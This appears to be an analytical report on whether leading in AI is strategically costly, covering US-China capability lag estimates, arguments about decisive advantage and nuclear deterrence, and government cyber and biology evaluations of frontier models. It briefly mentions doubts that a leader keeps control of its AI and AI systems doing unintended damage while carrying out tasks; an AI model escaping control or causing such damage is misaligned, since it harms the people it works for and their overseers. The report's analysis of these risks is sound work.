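# Does leading in AI carry high strategic costs for the country that leads?

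## What does it mean for a country to lead in AI, and who leads now?

A country leads in artificial intelligence (AI) when its developers build more capable systems than developers in any other country. The systems that matter most are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that scores models on a common scale, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. China is second, with strong models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. The US government treats staying ahead of China as a national aim.

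A country's capability lead is the margin by which its best models outperform another country's. The follower lag is the time the follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader has reached it. Developers need compute, meaning chips and data centres, both to train models and to run them. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The leading US companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to these "closed" models. Most leading Chinese companies publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Comparing open with closed models is therefore a rough way to compare China with the United States.

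### The kinds of lead

A country can be ahead in one part of AI and behind in another. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre describe five races between the United States and China. The first is the race to innovate, with AGI (AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks) as the prize. Three others are to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries would do better not to run. In 2025, Kahl and Mitre thought the United States had a narrow lead in the first race and a far more precarious position in the other four. The evidence is good for some of these races and very thin for others.

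The American lead is widest in compute, which feeds the race to innovate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top US labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power and that spare electricity cannot replace advanced chips. She also doubts that China has an advantage in talent, noting that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025.

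The evidence on who leads in military use is little more than informed opinion. Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage because the state obliges civilian firms to share technology with the military, while US security agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the newest models. Their judgement is about institutions and doesn't include a count of what either side has put into service. It is also more than a year old, so it can't settle who is ahead.

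Surveys disagree about whether China or the United States has adopted AI more widely. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three. SAS and Coleman Parkes Research found in 2024 that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. McKinsey found almost no gap in March 2025, with 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. Microsoft, counting people instead of organisations, put use at 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese and 26.3 percent of working-age Americans in November 2025, which still comes to about 2.6 Chinese users for every American one. China is clearly ahead in factories, with 2,027,200 industrial robots at work in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States. The United States leads in cloud computing, where three of its companies hold more than half of the world market. The two countries' figures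 are also hard to separate, because some US companies use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

Who leads the global AI market depends on whether one measures revenue or reach. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. But models whose weights are released for free bring in little revenue by design. On reach, Kahl and Mitre point to developing countries where China offers "good enough" systems and subsidised infrastructure while US investment goes to richer partners.

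US developers appear to manage risk better in their products. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government bodies that test frontier models, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). The public versions of the closed US models they compared it with do have such safeguards. Government rules have more gaps. The White House has a voluntary review of closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

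The American lead is firm in models and compute, mixed in adoption and markets, and unproven in military use. Arguments about the strategic costs of leading mostly concern models, where researchers also measure the lead most closely.

### How a follower lag is computed

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the usual recipe. Take a follower's model with release date D and score S. Find T, the earliest date on which any of the leader's models scored S or more. The lag is D − T.

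Here is an example using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scored lower, at 149.71. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, scored 153.45. So T is 18 November 2025, and the lag is 153 days, or five months.

That figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a confidence interval from 148.44 to 159.28. The low end is below the score of GPT-5 (150.00), which was more than eight months old when Kimi K2.6 came out, and the high end is above the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. Errors that push all models' scores the same way cancel out in a comparison, so the real uncertainty is probably much smaller than this range suggests. Still, a lag for a single model should be given a margin of a couple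 of months.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes a second difficulty, which is that models arrive in jumps and two models almost never have the same score. Measuring the lag from the leader's model with the next-higher score makes it too short. Gemini 3 Pro is an example here, because US developers were presumably capable of 151.60 somewhat before they released a model at 153.45. Measuring from the model with the next-lower score makes the lag too long. To avoid both errors, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines.

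The estimated size of a lead depends on the method used to measure it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. But it also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months.

### The latest measurements

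Two government bodies publish their own estimates of the lag. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated the lag from fitted trend lines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further results from the autumn.

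| Who measured, and when | Follower and test | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models, general index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models, visual and spatial reasoning | about 7 months |
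| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese models overall, a reading of earlier estimates | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is roughly half a year, give or take two months. It is harder to say whether it is growing or shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap narrowed. Epoch's October figure comes from different cyber tests, so it can't show that the gap has widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that the lag could reach nine months. That forecast assumes that US restrictions on chips and on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) will remain effective, and it treats Epoch's cyber result as a measure of AI in general.

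Rankings change much faster than any of these figures. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline had some basis, since Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one test of web-page coding, and the company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world on its general index. It had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. In late November Artificial Analysis gave 65 points to the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 to the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, though a recent change in its method had somewhat lowered Chinese models' scores relative to others.

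A follower's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a new model. The US lead over China will therefore look unusually small on the day of a big Chinese release and unusually large just before it.

Kimi K3 also shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. UK AISI / CAISI tested it on a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Given 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best US models did so about 20 times.

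Public scores can make a follower look closer than it is. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared level with US models about two months old. CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, put the gap at eight months. V4 Pro scored 90 percent to GPT-5.5's 96 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 44 percent to 78 percent on CAISI's private software test. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, and a test on which every model scores above 85 percent may not separate good models from very good ones. Comparing only released models also understates the American lead, because US companies often use their strongest models internally for months before release, whereas Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk estimates that this adds about two months to the lead.

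Other errors make the follower look worse than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The newsletter Interconnects objects that Epoch and CAISI both test coding with a bare command line and a fixed budget, although developers train their models to work inside much richer coding tools. It adds that a few of CAISI's tests have a huge effect on the overall result. These complaints are reasonable and a good reason not to rely on CAISI's eight-month estimate alone. But the errors would have to shift the estimate by several months to turn a half-year lag into parity.

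Percentage gaps are a poor measure of who leads in AI, because a small gap can correspond to a lag of several months. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a 2.7 percent difference between the top US and Chinese models, and China Daily, a state newspaper, gives about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Both figures make the two countries look nearly tied. But Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out, even though GPT-5.4 Pro, which was already on sale, scored only 4 percent higher on Epoch's index.

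### Leading, parity and trailing

The costs people attribute to leading are the leakage of expensive advances to rivals, the security risks created by a country's own models, the incentive for rivals to attack or sabotage, the pressure to cut corners on safety, and dependence on a lead that may not last. Whether any of these is high depends on what the country would face if it were instead trailing or at parity, with models about as good as its rival's. Only the part of a cost that would be smaller in one of those positions is a cost of leading.

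Criminals or hostile states could use a frontier model to break into a country's computers. This risk is a burden on the country that builds such models, but a large part of it comes from the technology's existence, whoever is ahead. The Korea Times reports that Chen Yixin, who heads China's state security ministry, named Claude and GPT in September as tools that make it easier to find and "weaponize" software flaws. China trails in AI and worries about the same attacks, but it has less say over how the models work and who may use them.

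A lead in AI can disappear in two ways. The follower can catch up, so that both countries have the strongest models, or the leader can slow down and wait, so that both have weaker models for a time. These two kinds of parity carry different dangers, so anyone who argues that leading has high strategic costs should specify which kind they mean.

The size of the lead also matters. A rival six months behind may react differently from one that expects never to catch up, and a government two years ahead has choices that one two months ahead does not. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it felt able to slow down, and none had a clear answer.

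## Would a lead in the next few years be decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority great enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals indefinitely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined it as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination", according to an essay by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis. If a lead in AI would bring that much power, almost any strategic cost of leading is worth accepting, because countries that trail would be at the leader's mercy. The costs matter far more if a lead brings only the ordinary benefits of being good at an important technology.

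The United States leads by roughly half a year, which is unlikely to be decisive. But the argument that such a lead could be decisive is partly sound, and it would be harder to dismiss if the lead were longer and came at the wrong moment.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made one of the most influential cases that a lead in AI would be decisive in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from his essay and other experts' statements. In this argument, AI systems become good enough to do AI research, which speeds up progress. The country that gets there first pulls further ahead. Its better AI gives it an economy and armed forces that no rival can match, and those forces can disarm even a rival with nuclear weapons. The argument also assumes that the leader keeps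 control of its own AI systems, which many experts doubt. A lead is decisive in this way only if all five claims are true. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 percent.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a milder case. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and militaries by 2028, and argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by then if it tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. The company thinks such a lead would reinforce itself by attracting allies, customers and talent. But it rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects the contest to continue. Anthropic sells frontier models and would profit from policies that hold back Chinese competitors, so its arguments should be checked closely. The lead it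 hopes for is also two to four times as long as the present one.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

Anthropic says that AI increasingly helps to develop new AI models, but its paper gives no figure for the gain. The relevant figure is the speed of research as a whole, which can rise much less than the share of the work that AI does. If programming takes up half the time of a research project, a model that did all the programming instantly would only make the project twice as fast, because the experiments would still take just as long.

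Forecasts for full automation are much higher. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, draws on work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who estimate that recent improvements in AI software have been worth a doubling of compute about every six months. If AI took over AI research completely, they think progress could become three to six times as fast, with a doubling every one or two months. This is a forecast, so it isn't evidence that the speed-up has begun.

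Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give reasons to expect less. Returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and AI models already follow this pattern, with each equal improvement taking several times as much compute as the one before. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to eventually limit progress, however clever the AI researchers become.

I find the point about diminishing returns persuasive as a reason to expect a smaller speed-up, but less so as a reason to expect the American lead to vanish. If chips are the bottleneck in AI research, whoever has the most chips benefits most from automating it, and the American lead is widest in compute. Anthropic makes this argument, reasoning that finding better algorithms takes many experiments and experiments take compute, so an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in algorithms. It cites an analysis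 which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

### Would a small lead widen?

Aschenbrenner argues that during a very rapid acceleration, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive because those months might separate human-level AI from AI well beyond that level. The estimates Sytsma cites let us check this with simple arithmetic.

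Suppose the leader fully automates its AI research and its progress speeds up fourfold, so that its software doubles in effectiveness every month and a half. The follower is six months behind and still needs six months for each doubling. Six months later, the follower reaches the point where the leader automated its research, but the leader's software has since doubled four more times, which would have taken two years at the old pace.

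If the follower now automates its own research and passes through the same stages at the same speed, it will stay six months behind however sharply progress accelerates. Aschenbrenner is right that the same six months can come to mean a much larger difference in ability. But the lag itself does not grow, so the leader has only six months to use each new ability before its rival has it too.

The lag grows if the follower has too few chips to move as fast as the leader. Suppose the follower's automated research achieves a doubling every three months, half the leader's pace. Six months after automating, the follower has completed two doublings, a level the leader reached nine months earlier. The lag has grown from six months to nine, and it will keep growing.

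Copying, however, helps rivals keep up with the leader. Arbel and Tokson give the example of OpenAI's o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked when it released the model in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek published a reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too.

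Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for making the most advanced chips. Those technologies depend on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. But AI runs on chips made with extreme ultraviolet lithography, so one of their exceptions is part of the AI supply chain. The more AI research depends on compute, the less a country without those chips gains from ideas that are easy to copy.

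Once a follower's AI systems start to improve themselves as fast as the leader's, the follower stops falling behind, but it catches up only if the leader slows down first, for instance because of diminishing returns. Arbel and Tokson also claim that followers will soon catch up at that point, which is too strong.

### Do the best models bring the strongest economy?

The diffusion argument against a decisive lead is that countries grow richer from a technology by using it, and the country that invents it may not use it best. Sytsma notes in a shorter post, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that Britain once dominated machinery and the United States once dominated semiconductors, but both leads eroded as others imitated them. Arbel and Tokson add that AI companies have trouble keeping customers, because users can switch to another model when it is cheaper or more convenient, and an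 AI model, unlike a social network, gains little from having many users.

Anthropic accepts much of this. It considers model quality the most important part of the contest, but says China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. Surveys disagree about which country uses AI more, so it is quite possible that the United States has the best models while China gets as much or more out of slightly worse ones.

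Still, past technologies are an imperfect guide. Factories were slow to benefit from earlier inventions partly because people had to reorganise their work to use them. An AI system that could do a whole job without human help might need much less reorganisation, and the economic case for a decisive lead depends on AI of that kind.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

In a February 2026 RAND report, Sytsma examines what conditions would turn a temporary lead in such AI into a lasting economic one. Sytsma calls the result a "decisive economic advantage", meaning that the income gap keeps widening through its own effects and the follower can't realistically close it in time to matter.

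The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each produces goods with capital, human workers and AI that can do any human job. Sytsma measures the gaps between the blocs on a logarithmic scale, so zero means they are equal. The gap in AI quality is *x*, the gap in how widely the economy uses AI is *z*, the gap in hardware is *h* and the gap in other capital is *k*. The gap in income per person is *y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*).

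The leader begins with a head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps change each year as follows (with simpler letters than Sytsma's for some of the constants):

- change in *x* = *a*·*x* + *β*·(*z* or *h*, whichever is smaller)
- change in *z* = *b*·*z* + *ρ*·*x* − *τ*·(*z* − *h*), where the last term applies only if *z* is larger than *h*
- change in *h* = *c*·*h* + *μ*·*y*

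The constants *a*, *b* and *c* describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower imitates and invests. At *a* = −0.14, for example, the gap in quality halves in about five years. A positive *a* means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster. The other constants connect the gaps. Using AI teaches developers how to improve it (*β*), better AI finds more uses (*ρ*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*). When use outruns hardware, *τ* acts as a brake.

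A lead lasts when these connections are stronger than the forces that shrink the gaps. If *a* and *b* are negative and hardware is plentiful, any lead widens when *β*·*ρ* is greater than *a*·*b*. If hardware is scarce and investors respond quickly, a lead widens when *β*·*μ* is greater than *a*·(*c* + *μ*).

In one of Sytsma's scenarios, hardware determines whether the lead lasts. The scenario sets *a*, *b* and *c* at −0.15, *β* at 0.2, *ρ* at 0.4 and *μ* at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, *β*·*ρ* (0.08) exceeds *a*·*b* (0.0225), so the lead would widen. With scarce hardware, *β*·*μ* (0.01) is less than *a*·(*c* + *μ*) (0.015), so the lead slowly fades because the leader can't get enough chips to use its advantage.

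Scarcity does not always help the follower. If the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, the follower can't afford to keep up, even when the technology spreads fairly freely. If *a* is positive, a lead widens for all values of the other constants within Sytsma's ranges.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen constants. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In 39 to 62 percent of the runs, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The share depended on the length of the head start and how fast capital adjusted. To reach that ratio from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but small, and the leader was on average 30 percent richer after 20 years.

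These shares depend on the values Sytsma chose for *a*, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five runs in eight assumed that AI progress is self-reinforcing. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 (about 78%) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the roughly 1,500 others. The simulations are good evidence that the economic argument depends on AI's effect on AI research, but they don't show how large that effect will be.

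The top value of *a* also rests on generous assumptions. Sytsma gets 0.5 by assuming that only the leader automates AI research, and that an eighth of the resulting software speed-up persists as a gap in overall quality. The simulation then keeps *a* fixed for 20 years. Even at 0.5, and leaving out the other feedbacks, the quality gap takes about 17 months to double. A follower that automated its own research six months after the leader would interrupt this growth well before the gap doubled. For a lead like today's, I therefore put much more weight on the runs in which *a* is small or negative.

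In the shorter post's model, the hundredfold gap takes a median of about 10 years to open when AI progress feeds on itself, though a few runs took only three. It takes about 14.5 years when the gap comes from investment and use alone. In this model, the next few years could determine whether the gap widens or narrows, but they would rarely be enough to produce dominance.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest option was to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and research at the same time. This prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips and could plausibly try this against China if it led. China has far less power to do the same to the United States, so the United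 States would have a better chance of recovering from behind than China would.

Sytsma acknowledges that the model leaves out accidents, misuse, loss of control, third countries and alliances, and that its constants never change. If catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but stay finite instead of growing forever. If AI couldn't replace every worker, the speed of divergence would change, but divergence would still be possible. Most important for this question, the model is about income and doesn't cover whether a richer country could defeat a poorer one.

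### How long would the leader have a new weapon to itself?

A better model helps an army only once soldiers, analysts or hackers are using it. Anthropic thinks that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drones, its country's government can field it "in weeks, not years". The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, calls a lead of a few months meaningless for military purposes because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Neither offers data on how long fielding takes.

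The disagreement is easier to judge with a formula. Call the time between having a capable model and using it in the armed forces the fielding time. Then the period in which only the leader has the new ability in service is:

exclusive time = follower lag + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time

If the rival is 6 months behind but needs only 18 months to field a new ability, while the leader needs 24, both countries' forces start using it in month 24. The rival has an equally good model in month 6 and fields it 18 months later. The leader's exclusive time is therefore zero, although it had the better model all along. The table compares this case with some others. The fielding times are illustrative.

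| Case | Follower lag (months) | Rival's fielding time (months) | Leader's fielding time (months) | Exclusive time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader fields more slowly | 6 | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| Both take two years | 6 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Both take one month | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Anthropic's hoped-for lead, leader fields more slowly | 12 to 24 | 18 | 24 | 6 to 18 |

The Cipher Brief's conclusion doesn't follow from its premise. If both countries take two years, the leader still gets its six months, only later. A short lead disappears when the leader is slower than its rival. There is some reason, though no hard data, to think the United States is slower. Kahl and Mitre think China's institutions give it an advantage. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, tells The Cipher Brief that most Pentagon AI programmes get stuck between prototype and trusted use. They need clean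 data, secure systems, clear authority and a connection to older equipment.

The time it takes to field a new AI model probably varies a great deal between uses. An intelligence agency can point a model at a rival's software almost as soon as it has access, so a delay of only weeks is believable for cyberattacks. Drone swarms need drones, factories, testing and training. Many military AI systems also work only with an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. A lead of six months could therefore matter a lot in cyber operations and very little on a battlefield.

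Faster AI progress would not shorten all of these steps. If fielding continued to take two years while models improved much faster, both armies would fight with AI far behind the best in their countries' laboratories.

### Could AI superiority defeat nuclear retaliation?

China has nuclear weapons, so an American advantage could not be decisive unless it removed China's ability to retaliate. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would give an advantage that is "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He argues that better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

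The political scientist James Fearon argues against the view that a lead in AI would be decisive in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He says nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. An attacker who wants to escape that threat must be almost certain of stopping every weapon. Fearon considers how AI might help the attacker do this and finds a countermeasure in most cases, often one that doesn't require advanced AI.

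If AI could hack the systems that control nuclear weapons, a state could disconnect those systems from every network. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked even now. If AI made missile defence nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country ahead of time, as traffickers smuggle drugs. If AI became very good at predicting generals' decisions, a general could choose between plans by flipping a coin.

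A surprise attack on the nuclear weapons themselves would be harder still. Very many steps would have to go right the first time, and the attacker could never rehearse them under real conditions. AI might produce better simulations, but without real tests nobody would know whether to trust them. Fearon concedes that he has no answer for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the smaller problems.

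His argument also implies that wealth does not give a country military dominance over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, yet it has been unable to make North Korea give up its own, and invading would be extremely dangerous. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where strength decides, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where the side willing to run the greater risk can win. On that view, even the hundredfold income gap in Sytsma's simulations would not let the leader safely conquer a nuclear-armed follower.

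I think Fearon's argument is stronger, because Aschenbrenner's requires AI to defeat every means of delivering nuclear weapons at once, while the defender needs only one that works. But Fearon's case has two weaknesses. First, he accepts that AI could weaken today's retaliatory forces and that states would then have to build new ones, at some risk. A very sudden advance might give the leader an opening before the rival had adapted. Second, nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion and from extortion over its most vital interests, but they are much less useful against hacking, economic pressure or the loss of influence abroad. A leader could gain a great deal in those ways without disarming anyone.

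Deterrence protects whichever country is behind. For the same reasons, American nuclear weapons would limit what China could do with its AI if it took the lead. Being behind is therefore less dangerous than the argument for a decisive lead implies, which weakens the case for doing whatever it takes to stay ahead.

Mateusz adds that a lead might not be decisive because much stronger countries often fail to get their way. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not achieve its aims in any of them. These examples are good evidence that military power does not easily reshape another society, but they are less convincing about AI, since the leading country might want only to shut down a rival's AI programme.

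### What could the leader do with a smaller advantage?

Even an overwhelming lead would last only if the leader used it to stop others from catching up. Arbel and Tokson see three ways to do that: conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation. Aschenbrenner hopes for a deal instead. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence, and China would agree in return to limits on the spread of the technology. But China would have little reason to accept unless it believed it had already lost, and a six-month lag is unlikely to convince it.

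Mateusz complains that most people who want the United States to race say little about what it should do after getting ahead. That question is most pressing if the lead is large but not decisive. The United States might then be able to negotiate with China from a stronger position, or win a war against it while suffering terrible losses, but not dictate terms.

Anthropic describes more modest uses for a lead of one or two years, which it says could give democracies time to write the rules for powerful AI and repair their own defences. There is already an example of such repairs. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. According to the company, the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security flaws in one month than in the whole of 2025. Those fixes will still protect Firefox users when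 other countries have models just as good, so even a lead of a few months can bring benefits that outlast it.

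## What security risks do frontier models create for the country that builds them?

Frontier models can harm the country that builds them in three main ways. Criminals or hostile states can use them for cyberattacks, since the skill that helped Firefox's makers repair their browser would also help someone trying to break into it. Terrorists or states can use them to help make biological weapons. AI systems can also do unintended damage while carrying out a task. The evidence is extensive for cyberattacks but thin for biological weapons, and the best evidence of unintended damage comes from a few incidents in the summer of 2026.

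*Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat means who might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability means how weak the target is, and consequence means how much damage would follow. Most tests of AI models measure only what an attacker could do with them. A model can get a high score even if nobody wants to attack, or if the likely targets are well defended.

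### Cyberattacks

In AISI's short cyber tests, a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level tests before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time.

A real attack takes many such steps in a row, so AISI also built The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network on which it later tested Kimi K3. The attacker starts with access to the network, which has about 20 computers, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to gain full control. Each model gets ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, the words and word pieces that models read and write. The table combines results from the Mythos Preview tests, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and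 the joint tests by UK AISI / CAISI.

| Model | Type | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US, closed | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | US, closed | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | US, closed | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | US, closed | 6 |
| Two best public closed models by August 2026 | US, closed | 6 and 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Chinese, open-weight | 0 |
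| Kimi K3 | Chinese, open-weight | 1 |

With only ten attempts, a model that completes three could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent, so the average number of steps is more informative. That average rose from 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview in April and 28.5 for the best US models in the summer.

A model can also become more dangerous between releases. The later version of Mythos Preview completed six attacks, compared with three for the earlier version. That difference might be luck, but the later version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

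The growth rate of these abilities is harder to estimate. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take human experts, and estimates the length of task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend, and its tests may be too easy to show this. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

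Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware, without the flaws that designers plant in simulated networks. Irregular, a company that tests models' ability to attack computer systems, did this work with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, completed 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a mobile device and a common web browser. The browser result is less alarming because Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections.

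Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is consistent with OpenAI's rating because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. On this evidence, an ordinary hospital or town council is in more danger than a military network whose owners have closed every weakness they know of.

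The heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave a joint warning about frontier models in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the US National Security Agency published on 22 June. They thought the models would exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, adding that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They told organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems and limit who can reach important ones.

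The statement contains no test results, so it is evidence only of what officials believed. It also doesn't mention the American lead, but officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. If so, the agencies were alarmed partly because the lead was shrinking.

### Biological weapons

AISI also tests models on difficult biology and chemistry questions. People with a PhD or similar experience scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. AISI reports that frontier models have since far surpassed these experts in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. But it says knowledge alone is far from enough to match a PhD researcher's help in a laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write laboratory procedures and work out why an experiment failed. It has seen considerable progress in both over two years.

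Hong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on practical help. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, they tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work and found no significant difference on their main measure.

The models may still have helped, because a trial of this size would probably detect a very large effect but could miss a moderate one. Suppose the trial had two equal groups and one novice in twenty would succeed without AI. If AI doubled that rate, about eight people would succeed with AI and four without it, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

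Trained biologists already have the manual skills that novices lack, so they might gain from a model's advice on planning or troubleshooting even if novices did not. A trial with novices therefore can't settle how much a model would help a state weapons programme.

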